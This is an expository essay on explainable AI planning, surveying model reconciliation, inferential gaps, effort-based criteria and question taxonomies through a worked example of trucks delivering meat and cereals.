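# Explaining an AI's plan to people who cannot check all of its reasoning

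## What does it mean to explain a plan to someone who could not have found it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action in advance, such as a route for a delivery truck or for a rescue robot in a damaged building. People use these programs because they can compare far more courses of action than a person can. For the same reason, the person who has to approve a plan often cannot tell whether it is any good. Explainable AI planning, a research area that took shape in the late 2010s, addresses this problem.

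### Three trucks and a package of meat

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task given to participants in a user study. The task is small enough to solve by hand and can illustrate all the basic concepts. A driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, both from the same depot. Driving from the depot to the grocer takes 10 minutes, and from the grocer to the butcher takes 15. A direct road from the depot to the butcher takes 20 minutes, but it crosses a bridge with a weight limit that only small trucks meet. Meat spoils after more than 21 minutes without refrigeration. Truck T1 is small and unrefrigerated, T2 is small and refrigerated, and T3 is large and unrefrigerated.

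A program can treat this as a planning problem, with a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the list of facts that hold at one moment, such as "T1 is at the depot". Each action has preconditions (the facts that must hold before it can happen), effects (the facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. Driving T1 from the depot to the butcher requires that T1 is at the depot and is light enough for the bridge. The action makes "T1 is at the butcher" true and "T1 is at the depot" false, and its cost is 20 minutes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) expresses this in set notation. An action can run in a state s only if its preconditions are a subset of s, and it then leads to the state (s \ dels) ∪ adds, which is s with the action's deleted facts removed and its added facts included. The starting state, the goal and these few action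 descriptions determine whether a given plan works and whether a better one exists.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. The planner is the program that computes the plan.

Krarup and colleagues also charge a few minutes for loading, boarding and unloading. Counting driving time alone, the three trucks come out as follows.

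| Truck | Grocer first | Butcher first | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2 (small, refrigerated) | 10 + 15 = 25 min | 20 + 15 = 35 min | 25 min |
| T1 (small, unrefrigerated) | meat arrives after 25 min, spoiled | 20 + 15 = 35 min | 35 min |
| T3 (large, unrefrigerated) | meat arrives after 25 min, spoiled | bridge closed to it | none |

T1 gets the meat over the bridge with one minute to spare. It could also deliver the cereals, return to the depot for the meat, and then cross the bridge, an option the table leaves out. Even if the depot has a cold store where the meat can wait, that round takes 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 minutes, so 35 is still the best T1 can do. T3's only route to the butcher goes past the grocer and takes 25 minutes, which is four minutes too long, and reordering the deliveries doesn't change that.

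A plan rests on the assumption that every action will have its intended effect. If the road between the grocer and the butcher sometimes floods, the planner needs a policy instead, which names an action for every state that may arise. A policy for T2 could be: from the depot, drive to the grocer; from the grocer, drive to the butcher if the road is open; otherwise, go back and take the bridge. This takes 25 minutes if the road is open and 40 if it is flooded. A policy has an expected cost (here, travel time) and, if some failures cannot be undone, a probability of reaching the goal. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) ranks policies first by that probability and uses expected cost to choose between those equally likely to succeed.

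### The alternative in the person's mind

Someone who asks "why does T1 go to the butcher first?" usually has an alternative in mind, most likely going first to the grocer, who is only ten minutes away. This alternative is called the foil. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that a person may state the foil fully, partly or not at all. "Why not use T2?" gives a partial foil, since it covers every plan that uses T2. "Why this plan?" has an implicit foil, which is all other plans.

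On their account, an explanation is anything that lets the person verify either that the foil is not a solution or that it is a solution but no better than the plan. For example, going to the grocer first is not a solution for truck T1, because the meat spoils, while going to the butcher first is a solution for T2 but takes ten minutes longer.

This definition leaves out how the planner found the plan. A log of its search helps developers debug the program, but whether a plan is valid or optimal depends only on the planning problem. Someone who accepts the problem as described can in principle judge the plan without knowing anything about the software.

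The qualifier "in principle" matters in that sentence because the amount a person has to check depends on the foil. If the foil is a single plan, the person can step through it and see it fail, or add up its cost, but if the foil is every other plan, the person has to rule all of them out. That takes a few lines of arithmetic for two customers, but one truck could visit ten customers in 3,628,800 different orders, not counting the choices of which truck to send and whether to return to the depot halfway.

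### Two ways to be puzzled

Suppose T2 is in the workshop and the planner sends T1 over the bridge on a 35-minute round. Two dispatchers object that T1 would finish in 25 minutes if it went to the grocer first.

The first dispatcher believes that meat keeps for an hour without refrigeration. Given that belief, her objection is sound. She is missing a fact, and once she has it, she can withdraw the objection on her own.

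The second dispatcher knows the 21-minute spoilage limit, every driving time, and what each truck can do. But he has never put the numbers together, so he hasn't noticed that the meat would be on the road for 25 minutes if it went by way of the grocer. Telling him the spoilage limit is useless because he already knows it.

The first dispatcher has a model gap, which is a difference between her understanding of the planning problem and the planner's. The second has an inferential gap, meaning that he and the planner agree about the problem but he has not worked out what the planner has. He could be expected to do so with only two deliveries, but with ten, people would normally have this gap.

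The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues has a compact notation for both. Write Π for the planning problem, τ for the property that the solution should have (for instance that it is optimal), π for the plan, and A for the planner's method of reasoning. Then

A : Π × τ ↦ π

means that the planner, given the problem and the required property, arrives at the plan. A superscript H marks what belongs to the human. In a model gap the person works from Πᴴ, a version of the problem that differs from Π. In an inferential gap the person has Π itself but reasons with Aᴴ, a weaker method, and Aᴴ does not lead from Π and τ to π. The explanation E has to make up the difference, so that Aᴴ together with E does get there. If both the problem and the reasoning match, the survey holds, there is nothing to explain.

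Sreedharan and colleagues (2025) treat the inferential gap as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. They define a function that gives the time a reasoner needs to establish a particular claim about a particular problem, which is infinite if the reasoner never manages it. They call such a claim an explanatory criterion, for example "no plan for T1 takes less than 35 minutes". A gap exists wherever the person's time differs from the system's, and the interesting cases are those where the person needs longer. A person's gap can therefore differ between claims about the same problem. The same dispatcher may see at a glance that one proposed round would spoil the meat but be unable to establish that no round beats the planner's.

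The two gaps are hard to tell apart because both dispatchers ask the same question in the same words. The gaps can also occur together. A model gap need not concern physical facts, since *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) allows that preferences and the standard of comparison may also count as part of the model. A third dispatcher who cares about fuel and not minutes would disagree with the planner about Π, even if they agreed on every fact about roads and meat.

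### Correcting the person's picture of the problem

Model reconciliation, the best-known method in the field, addresses the model gap, which is the difference between the planner's model and the person's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as an alternative to earlier work, in which planners justified their plans in terms of their own models. The paper called this a "soliloquy" that helps only a listener who shares the planner's model. In model reconciliation, the planner finds the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make its plan optimal in that model too, and sends the person those corrections.

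The search starts with the person's model and changes one item at a time (a fact about the starting state, a goal, a precondition, an effect or a cost) to match the planner's own model, so every correction is true as far as the planner knows. After each change, it computes the lowest-cost plan in the altered model. It stops when the plan being explained has a cost no higher than that plan's.

Their example is Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who does not know this sees the robot tuck its arm before carrying a block across the room and thinks the step is wasteful. To correct this, it is enough to tell the person that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves. For this plan, the person does not need to know that the torso must also be down, or that tucking the arm lowers it automatically.

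This short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later hear that the torso must be down, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a separate step for crouching. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that still holds after any further true correction. For Fetch, it consists of two facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso.

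The method works as intended for the first dispatcher. Suppose she also believes, wrongly, that the drive from depot to grocer takes 12 minutes. In her model, the grocer-first round then takes 27 minutes, so the planner's 35-minute round looks eight minutes too long. The smallest correction is to give her the 21-minute limit, which rules out the grocer-first round and leaves 35 minutes as the best time. Her mistake about the drive doesn't change that result, so the explanation leaves it out. The planner could also have avoided the need for an explanation by choosing the plan she expected, but then the meat would have gone bad before it arrived.

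There is some evidence that people can use explanations of this kind. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) had 27 participants judge a robot's routes on maps that could be out of date. Most of those who asked for corrections to the map then judged the route correctly. This was an easy test, though, because many people can find a short route on a corrected map by eye.

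Two recent papers make fair criticisms of the method, but neither addresses the assumption that matters most for a person who could not have found the plan. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects that the planner must already know the person's model, which is unrealistic where the person would have to spell it all out first. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions the insistence on optimal plans, because optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous change, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

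The notation reflects that assumption. The survey expresses the aim of model reconciliation as a corrected version of Πᴴ from which A arrives at π. Only the problem has the superscript for the human, not the method of reasoning, A, so the person receives the corrections and then, it seems, runs the planner. In the 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly assume that the human has the same computing power as the planner and can work out the optimal plan for any problem she is given.

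The second dispatcher has every fact right, so his model is the same as the planner's, and the plan is already optimal in it. The smallest correction needed to make the plan optimal is therefore no correction, so the method gives him an empty explanation and he is as puzzled as before.

Something similar happened in the 2018 study. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map and the robot had nothing to correct, although they lost points for each request. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this partly to a scoring scheme that rewarded caution and partly to the mental effort of judging a route, since people are not optimal planners. The figure comes from only 40 cases, and the study cannot separate the two causes. But the second cause is an inferential gap, even though the experiment was about model gaps.

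A sentence like "by way of the grocer the meat arrives after 25 minutes, and it keeps for 21" would help the second dispatcher. Everything in it follows from what he already believes, so it would be redundant to a perfect reasoner, and a method that measures explanations by the facts they change cannot find it. A planning problem has endlessly many true consequences of this sort, nearly all of them useless to him. Picking the right one requires some idea of which steps he can work out alone, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their 2024 book that the field is still far from an accurate model of how much a human can compute.

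## When is an explanation adequate for a person with limited reasoning capacity?

The dispatcher knew every fact and still overlooked the spoiled meat, so he needs an explanation that supplies the reasoning steps he missed. Which steps he missed depends on how people plan and where they stop planning.

### How people plan when they cannot try everything

Cognitive scientists usually describe planning as a search through a tree, where each fork is a situation and each branch is an action the person could take there. With K options at each of N steps, the tree holds Kᴺ sequences of actions (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, 2026). Five options at each of ten steps make 9,765,625 sequences. Someone who looks only three steps ahead has just 125 to consider, but learns nothing about what comes after the third step.

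Brain recordings give a rough idea of how long a full search would take. Researchers using magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields from brain activity, have found people simulating a plan at about 800 milliseconds per state. Ten customers can be visited in 3,628,800 possible orders, many of which begin with the same stops. If a dispatcher imagines each shared stretch only once, she still has to imagine 9,864,100 arrivals, which would take 91 days without sleep. The recordings also show faster sequences, with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, but even at that speed she would need four and a half days. These speeds come from small laboratory tasks, so these estimates are only illustrative.

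People therefore search a small part of the tree. Researchers cannot directly observe which part, so they write a program that plans in a particular way, fit it to people's choices, and check how well it predicts those choices.

People prune the options they consider when planning. In an experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, participants moved through a network by making a series of two-way choices, each of which brought a gain or a loss. The best route went through large losses to reach later gains. Participants looked ahead along several branches but dropped the unpromising ones. Pruning saves people a lot of effort, but it can make them miss a good plan that starts badly. For example, sending truck T1 to the butcher first means starting with a 20-minute drive even though another customer is ten minutes away. A dispatcher may well drop that option before he considers the meat.

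People also look fewer steps ahead when planning takes more effort. In another experiment, participants traced a path through a lattice of disks scrolling down a touchscreen and earned more for larger disks. Their paths fitted a model that plans several steps ahead. To save effort, they looked fewer steps ahead or updated their plan less often, without making their calculations less precise. Other work suggests that people divide a task into subtasks and form a simplified picture of it with just enough detail to solve it. Beyond the steps they plan, they may rely on habit, meaning a sense of how well similar situations have turned out before.

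The most detailed evidence on how far ahead people look comes from 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to go through. Researchers fitted a program to players' moves. It scores a position by the patterns on the board, follows the most promising moves first and prunes the rest. It also skips some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. The fits to individual players indicate that experts look further ahead than novices and miss fewer patterns.

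A planning depth is therefore an estimate from a fitted program. It differs between people and probably within one person too, since time pressure affects it, so an explainer cannot look up how many steps people manage and cut every explanation to that length. In chess, researchers still disagree about whether strong players search deeper or recognise more patterns, and Kuperwajs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in that game.

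Effort also depends on motivation. An analysis of 12.5 million online chess games found that players spent longer on positions where thinking helped more, and that this pattern was stronger in better players. So a dispatcher may well check a plan carefully when she sees that an error would be serious, and approve a plan that looks routine with little checking.

### Putting a number on the effort

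Sreedharan and colleagues include the person's effort in their definition of an explanation. Suppose all three trucks are available, the planner proposes the 25-minute round with T2, and a dispatcher asks "why not T1?". Sreedharan and colleagues write this question as a pair ⟨π, Π′⟩, where π is the planner's plan (T2's round, grocer first) and Π′ is the set of foils (every plan that uses T1).

The next ingredient is a threshold, which is either a lower bound on the cost or an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. An explanatory criterion is a threshold that a foil would have to break to be preferred to the plan. T1 would have to finish in less than 25 minutes to be preferred to T2, so the criterion, κ, is "no plan that uses T1 takes less than 25 minutes". For T3, which cannot deliver the meat unspoiled, the criterion would be "no plan that uses T3 has any chance of reaching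 the goal".

The paper gives two versions of this definition, and only the second works for costs. The first, for explicitly listed foils, requires the plan to meet the threshold and every foil to fail it. That cannot happen with a lower bound on cost, because 35 minutes meets any lower bound that 25 minutes meets. The second version restricts the planning problem to the foils and requires all of them to meet the bound. With T2 and T3 removed, every remaining plan takes at least 25 minutes, as it should. In the paper's notation, M ⊨ κ means that the criterion κ holds in the problem M.

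The person's effort then enters as the time needed to establish the criterion, which is infinite for someone who never manages it:

Comp : 𝕄 × 𝕂 → ℝ ∪ {∞}

Here 𝕄 is the set of planning problems and 𝕂 the set of criteria. Comp_H is the function for the human and Comp_sys the one for the system, so the inferential gap becomes

Comp_sys(M, κ) ≠ Comp_H(M, κ)

Taken literally, this definition implies a gap between almost everyone and every computer on every question, since two reasoners rarely need exactly the same time. It also leaves out what matters to the dispatcher, which is whether he can settle the question in the time he is willing to give it.

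To establish κ by brute force, he has to list each round that T1 could drive, check the meat and add up the minutes. There are four sensible rounds, counting the two that return to the depot between shops. He can also establish κ without considering meat or bridges. Any truck needs at least 10 + 15 = 25 minutes to visit both shops, and T2 already does it in 25, so T1 cannot be faster. Sreedharan and colleagues reduce Comp_H mainly by leaving out parts of the problem in this way.

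Even then, a person may not see why the criterion holds. The remaining ingredient is the witness, which is extra material that demonstrates it. Sreedharan and colleagues sort the witnesses in the literature into three kinds, and each has a counterpart for T1:

- A proof would go through all of T1's rounds, or rule them out in groups.
- An existential witness is an example, such as a single round traced step by step: depot to butcher, 20 minutes; butcher to grocer, 15 more; total 35.
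- A counterfactual witness describes a case in which the criterion fails. It would have to be a change that makes T1 faster than 25 minutes, such as a new road that takes ten minutes from the grocer to the butcher. T1 would then finish in 20, with the meat still fresh.

The complete message to the person consists of the criterion (which can remain unspoken), the simplified problem and the witness.

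A traced example is easy to follow, and Sreedharan and colleagues used one as the witness in their user study. But one 35-minute round does not show that T1 has no 20-minute round, so tracing it would fully answer the dispatcher only if he had asked about that particular round. He asked about T1 in general, so he has to trust that the planner picked T1's best round. A proof would remove the need for trust, but Sreedharan and colleagues concede that exact, readable proofs are very hard to produce for most questions, and that most proofs in use skip steps.

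### Finding a plan and following an argument

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* represents every reasoner's limits with a planning capability, which is a partial function from planning problems to plans. The function is partial because it returns nothing for problems where the reasoner finds no plan. For a human, the outcome depends on how well she understands the problem and how much patience and effort she is willing to put in.

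This account allows for mistakes, because the plan that a person's capability returns may be invalid. For example, the dispatcher who had every fact right but hadn't added them up plans the grocer-first round for T1 even when given the correct problem, and the meat spoils. No value of Comp_H fits him, because Comp_H records how long a person takes to settle a question, or that they never settle it, and he settled it quickly but wrongly.

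However, planning capability is the ability to find plans, and a person who has to approve a plan only needs to check it. Many people who would never find the best route between ten customers can add up its driving times. The account also has a loose standard for success. A person's capability may change during a dialogue because she understands the problem better, thinks harder, or simply decides that the planner's solution is good enough. The dialogue ends when she is satisfied, so an explanation can meet this standard even if she gives up and approves the plan without understanding it.

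Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, set a stricter standard. They treat an explanation as a tree of statements. Some are hypotheses, which the explainer puts forward without support, and the others follow from statements higher up. A listener understands the explanation if and only if she can justify every hypothesis and every step from premises to conclusion.

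For T1's grocer-first round, the hypotheses are the driving times, the lack of refrigeration and the 21-minute limit, and the late arrival and spoiled meat follow from them. The dispatcher who thinks that meat keeps for an hour cannot justify the 21-minute limit. The other dispatcher, who had all the facts, can justify every hypothesis and every step but had never drawn the conclusion.

The usual rules of justification logic, the formal system on which Luo and colleagues build, do not allow for a person with limited reasoning capacity. Under those rules, anyone who can justify both F and "if F, then G" can thereby justify G. Luo and colleagues drop this rule on the grounds that people's limited reasoning power keeps them from drawing every consequence of what they accept. On their account, this is why people need explanations, which connect beliefs the listener already had.

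Sometimes only one step of an explanation is too hard for the listener. A trainee may accept that T1 can't take the meat past the grocer and still not see why its round must then take 35 minutes. The explainer can add that T1 has to go straight over the bridge, which takes 20 minutes, and only then on to the grocer, which takes 15. To find the difficult step, Luo and colleagues have the listener mark each statement with a 1 if she can follow it and a 0 if she can't. The explainer looks for a statement marked 0 whose premises are all marked 1, since she couldn't follow the inference from those premises. He can explain that statement further, or answer the original question in a completely different way if that looks easier.

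They prove that such a conversation will reach an explanation the listener would understand, if the explainer knows of one. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and their definition of understanding doesn't account for effort. A list of all 3,628,800 rounds through ten customers, with the driving time for each added up, would count as an explanation that anyone who can add understands, because they could justify each line. But the listener would never get to the end of the list, and Comp_H is meant to account for that limit.

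### Explanations that made people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found a case in which explanations seem to have done harm. All of the accounts above assume that an explanation can at worst fail to help.

One paper compared people who studied examples with an explanation and people who studied the examples alone. The explanatory effect is the first group's mean accuracy on new cases minus the second group's. If it is negative, the explanation is harmful.

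The task was the Island Game, which is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. Each of three islands has three territories, the territories carry resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. Ai and colleagues disguised the game because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. They thought this was because the adults already knew the game and the schoolchildren could not take in so much information.

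A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses. When you can win in two moves, the rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is free. Your opponent can block only one of your pairs, so you win with the other. If you count pairs, you don't have to imagine each of your opponent's replies. The rule for winning in three moves includes the two-move rule and has seven clauses when written out.

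Two groups of 29 online participants, all with middling scores on a first test, practised on nine positions and saw which moves were right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures based on the program's rules. Everyone then took a second test, which used rotated and flipped versions of the first test's positions.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | no benefit |
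| Win in two moves | the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | the group with explanations started level with the other and then got worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule has to be simple enough for people to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move amounts to "make the move that wins", and applying it is no less work than looking for that move without the rule.

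For the upper edge of the window, they assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules, and they put a limit on how many a group can handle:

B = mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of clauses everyone in the group can grasp, m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are about a million possible rules with four clauses and about 34 billion with seven.

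The experiment supports the window only weakly. Ai and colleagues estimated n from what participants in the same experiment managed to put into words (two clauses for the online group, four for a group of students), then observed that the seven-clause rule exceeded it. A proper test would fix the limit beforehand. The students' scores are inconclusive because the comparison included only seven people with explanations and two without.

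The task also differs from approving a plan because participants had to learn a rule and then play without seeing it, whereas a dispatcher can consult the explanation while checking the plan. But dispatchers also learn from the plans they see. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of a complicated rule, which could easily happen with the trucks. Someone who learns from T1's plan that "trucks without refrigeration go to the butcher first" will eventually try to send T3 over a bridge that can't carry it.

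### Which requirements hold up

An adequate explanation should be true, sufficient for the question, easy to check, short, and fitted to the listener. These five requirements follow from this work or underlie it. They conflict with each other, as five possible answers to "why not T1?" show.

| Answer | True? | Settles the question? | Work left for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 has no refrigeration. | yes | no, since T1 can take the meat over the bridge | none |
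| T1 can't get the meat to the butcher in time. | no | it would if it were true | compare 20 minutes with 21 |
| T1 needs at least 35 minutes. | yes | yes | think of every round T1 could drive |
| No truck can visit both shops in under 25 minutes, and T2 takes 25. | yes | only as far as T1 being no faster | compare the routes between three places |
| T1 has to take the meat straight over the bridge or it spoils. That takes 20 minutes, and the grocer adds at least 15. | yes | yes | check the grocer before and after the butcher |

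An adequate explanation must be true, even if a false one would meet the other requirements better. Suppose the dispatcher is told that truck T1 can't get the meat to the butcher in time. This explanation is brief and leads him to choose the right truck today, but it is false, because T1 could get there in time by taking the bridge. If T2 is in the workshop tomorrow and the planner sends T1 over the bridge, he will think that the planner has made a mistake.

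"T1 has no refrigeration" is a bad explanation to give a busy dispatcher, even though it is true, takes no time to check, and may well satisfy him. It leaves out that the lack of refrigeration matters only because it forces T1 to take the longer round. If he treats it as the whole reason, he will object to T1 again tomorrow.

Whether an answer is sufficient depends on what the person wants to do with it. The fact that no truck can beat 25 minutes proves the criterion κ, so it is enough for a dispatcher who only wants to know that T2 is as fast as possible. But if he would like to keep T2 free for another job, he also needs the 35-minute figure for T1, because the first fact leaves open whether T1 would be just as fast.

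Shortness is the weakest of the five requirements, because a short explanation can leave nearly all the work to the person. Suppose the round with ten customers includes a school and a baker, and the dispatcher asks why it doesn't start at the school. If the planner answers, "No round that starts at the school meets every deadline", she would have to go through 362,880 orders for the other nine customers to check it. A longer answer would be, "The school is 30 minutes from the depot. The baker is another 25 minutes from there by the fastest road, and he needs his flour within 40 minutes of the start." She then only has to add 30 and 25 to see that the baker would get his flour late in all 362,880 orders.

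A user study by Sreedharan and colleagues offers a little evidence for this. On the same question, people who answered correctly took about 300 seconds with an explanation of 3,211 characters and about 370 seconds with one of 2,274 characters. The margins of error overlap, so the result does not prove that the longer text was easier, but character count was a poor guide to the time people needed.

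Length does matter when the person has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. The seven-clause rule in the Island Game required this because each clause made sense only together with the others. The answer about the baker does not, because the dispatcher can forget the steps once she has worked out that he gets his flour after 55 minutes.

Because Comp_H belongs to a particular person, fitting the explanation to the listener is almost the same requirement as making it easy to check. The two differ when the explainer doesn't know who is listening. A dispatcher who thinks that meat keeps for an hour may need to hear where the 21-minute limit comes from, and without that she may reject everything that follows. Her colleague doesn't need it, but hearing it takes him only a few seconds. Luo and colleagues similarly have the explainer choose the available explanation with the fewest statements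 and steps that the listener might be unable to justify, using the number of steps only to break ties.

An adequate explanation must be true and must settle the question the person needs to decide. Checking it must also take her less effort than she is willing to spend, and less than working out the answer herself. Shortening an explanation often makes it easier to check, but sometimes makes it harder.

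### How well can anyone estimate the effort?

The effort requirement is useful only if the explainer can estimate Comp_H, which nobody can currently do well. Sreedharan and colleagues say an exact description of the function would be hard to obtain because it would have to capture how people reason. They consider using psychological models of limited reasoning but know of none they could apply directly. They also consider learning the function from data on human subjects but know of no method that would produce it in the form they need.

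In practice, researchers use two substitutes. One is to measure how long an automated solver takes to show that the criterion is met, or how large the problem description is. The other is to run a user study to find which kinds of simplification help readers most, and apply those first.

Using a solver's time to estimate how hard a problem is for a person is an odd choice in a theory that starts from the difference between people and machines. It would do no harm if the same problems were easier for both, because choosing an explanation only requires a ranking. But solving time and description size, the two substitutes for human difficulty, do not always give the same ranking. On one set of 15 test problems, simplification cut the average description to about an eighth of its size but raised the solver's average time from 0.06 to 0.13 seconds. An explainer would therefore choose the simplified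 problem when going by size but the original when going by solving time.

Ai and colleagues' measure of the work needed to apply a rule has a similar weakness. It adds up the symbols a computer handles while applying the rule to a position, so a board of nine squares counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. The measure uses no data about people, and it ignores the work needed to apply the basic concepts. For example, counting the pairs on a board adds only the symbols needed to write the concept down, although finding the pairs is probably the hard part for someone new to the game.

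The program for 4-in-a-row is fitted to human data, and researchers can adjust it to a single player. But it predicts which move that player will choose, not Comp_H, the time someone needs to establish a claim. It also depends on a list of patterns specific to that game, and nobody has a comparable list for delivery rounds.

The procedure of Luo and colleagues needs less advance knowledge of the listener, because she reports after each explanation what she could not follow. Luo and colleagues assume that her reports are accurate, and the procedure works as long as they are. The dispatcher who wanted to send T1 past the grocer would have been a difficult listener, because he had no reason to report that anything was missing. He was sure that his round took 25 minutes, and he was right.

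## What do people ask about a plan?

The dispatcher who has the 25-minute round in mind will probably ask why the planner didn't choose it. An explainer learns from that question which alternative the dispatcher is considering, and so what an explanation has to show. Researchers first listed such questions by thinking about what people might want to know. Later they collected questions from people who had watched a plan unfold.

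### Six questions to start from

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed six questions, and several later papers built on them. Suppose T2 is in the workshop again and the planner sends T1 on its 35-minute round over the bridge. The six questions might then come up like this:

- Why did you do that? ("Why does T1 cross the bridge?")
- Why didn't you do something else? ("Why doesn't T1 go to the grocer first?")
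- Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine? ("Why is it quicker than returning to the depot between the shops?")
- Why can't you do that? ("Why can't T3 make the delivery?")
- Why do I need to replan at this point? (T1 has lost two minutes in traffic, so the meat would arrive after 22 minutes and spoil.)
- Why do I not need to replan at this point? (On another day T2 loses the same two minutes, but its meat is refrigerated.)

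Someone who asks "Why didn't you do something else?" hasn't said what would make the alternative better. One plan may be faster and another cheaper, so Fox and colleagues point out that the planner has to infer which measure the person has in mind. If the person asks why the plan is quicker, the measure is clear. A planner that was minimising something else, such as fuel, can validly give that as its answer, as long as its plan does use less fuel.

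"Why did you do that?" can mean different things depending on the length of the plan. In a long plan, the person may have lost track of what an action is for, and naming the later action that depends on it is enough of an answer. In a short plan, the purpose is usually obvious, so Fox and colleagues think the person more likely means "I would have done something else".

The researchers drew this list from their own analysis of planning and did not claim it was complete. For example, it leaves out plans with uncertain outcomes and questions about the planner's effort, such as whether ten more minutes of computing would produce a much better plan.

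### What people asked when they watched a plan

The first user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. They watched three animations: a family crossing a river under restrictions on who may sail the boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot placing objects on a grid. They learned the rules of each task beforehand. They could ask anything about the river crossing, but their questions about the other two tasks had to be about decisions or actions in the plan. They rewatched each animation until they had no more questions, which took 44 minutes on average for all three.

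They asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". The researchers sorted the "why" questions about the plans into seven formal types. Here are the types with the number of questions in each, and an example for T1's round, assuming that it leaves the depot at 9:00:

- FQ1 (17 questions) asks why an action is missing: "Why doesn't T1 return to the depot between the shops?"
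- FQ2 (75) asks why an action is there: "Why does T1 cross the bridge?"
- FQ3 (35) proposes another action at the same point: "Why does T1 drive to the butcher from the depot and not to the grocer?"
- FQ4 (6) asks why an action happens outside a time window: "Why does T1 reach the grocer at 9:35, when he only takes deliveries before 9:30?"
- FQ5 (10) is about order: "Why does the butcher come before the grocer?"
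- FQ6 (2) asks why an action doesn't happen within a time window: "Why is there no delivery between 9:00 and 9:15?"
- FQ7 (6) asks why an action doesn't happen earlier or later: "Why doesn't T1 leave at least ten minutes later?"

The remaining 17 questions were the "what" and "how" questions, plus six "why" questions unrelated to planning, such as why a square in the animation had turned green.

An earlier list in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) included five of these types and would have covered 143 of the 151 questions about the plans. The two new types, FQ6 and FQ7, are about timing.

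The researchers concluded that 89.9% of all the questions were contrastive, meaning that they asked "why this rather than that?", but they supplied the alternative themselves whenever a participant had not stated one. If someone asked why an action was in the plan, the researchers took the alternative to be a plan without it. The study is therefore good evidence that people ask "why" about plans even when they are free to ask anything (65 of the 67 questions about the river crossing were "why" questions), but weaker evidence that they have a particular alternative in mind. Only the 35 questions of type FQ3, about a fifth of the total, proposed an action to replace the one in the plan.

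The participants also knew the rules of each task, which people often don't when they start using a planner. When engineers introduced automated planning for drilling, users at first asked mainly about the planner's model, to check that they understood it and that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they began asking about particular actions. The seven types are therefore most relevant to people with an inferential gap rather than a model gap.

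People also ask different questions when they can change the plan. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, interviewed people at a manufacturing company who were going to use a planning system. They drew six types of question from the interviews. Only two begin with "why", asking why the task is unsolvable and why the plan does not meet a goal. The others ask how to make the task solvable, how to achieve a goal, whether a goal is possible, and what would happen if the planner had to meet it. Someone who has to produce next week's schedule has more reason to ask how to get a different result than someone watching an animation.

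### A classification that claims to be complete

Sreedharan and colleagues classify questions by what the answer must establish. They say their classification covers all contrastive questions in stochastic planning, where actions can have several possible outcomes.

A person can compare a policy's expected cost or its chance of reaching the goal with a figure of her own ("Why does it take more than 30 minutes?") or with an alternative ("Why not use T3?"). If she proposes an alternative, the planner's own result becomes the figure to beat. Every question then comes down to one of three claims about the policies she is asking about:

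- None of them costs less than a certain amount.
- None of them has any chance of reaching the goal.
- None of them has more than a certain chance of reaching the goal.

The claim that there is no chance is the claim about a certain chance with that chance set to zero. Sreedharan and colleagues list it separately because people who are not used to probabilities still ask why something is impossible, and because impossibility is easier to explain. To show that T3 can't deliver the meat unspoiled, an explainer can assume perfect luck with traffic and still get 25 minutes. That assumption doesn't help show that a delivery has at most a 90% chance of success, because with perfect luck it would always succeed.

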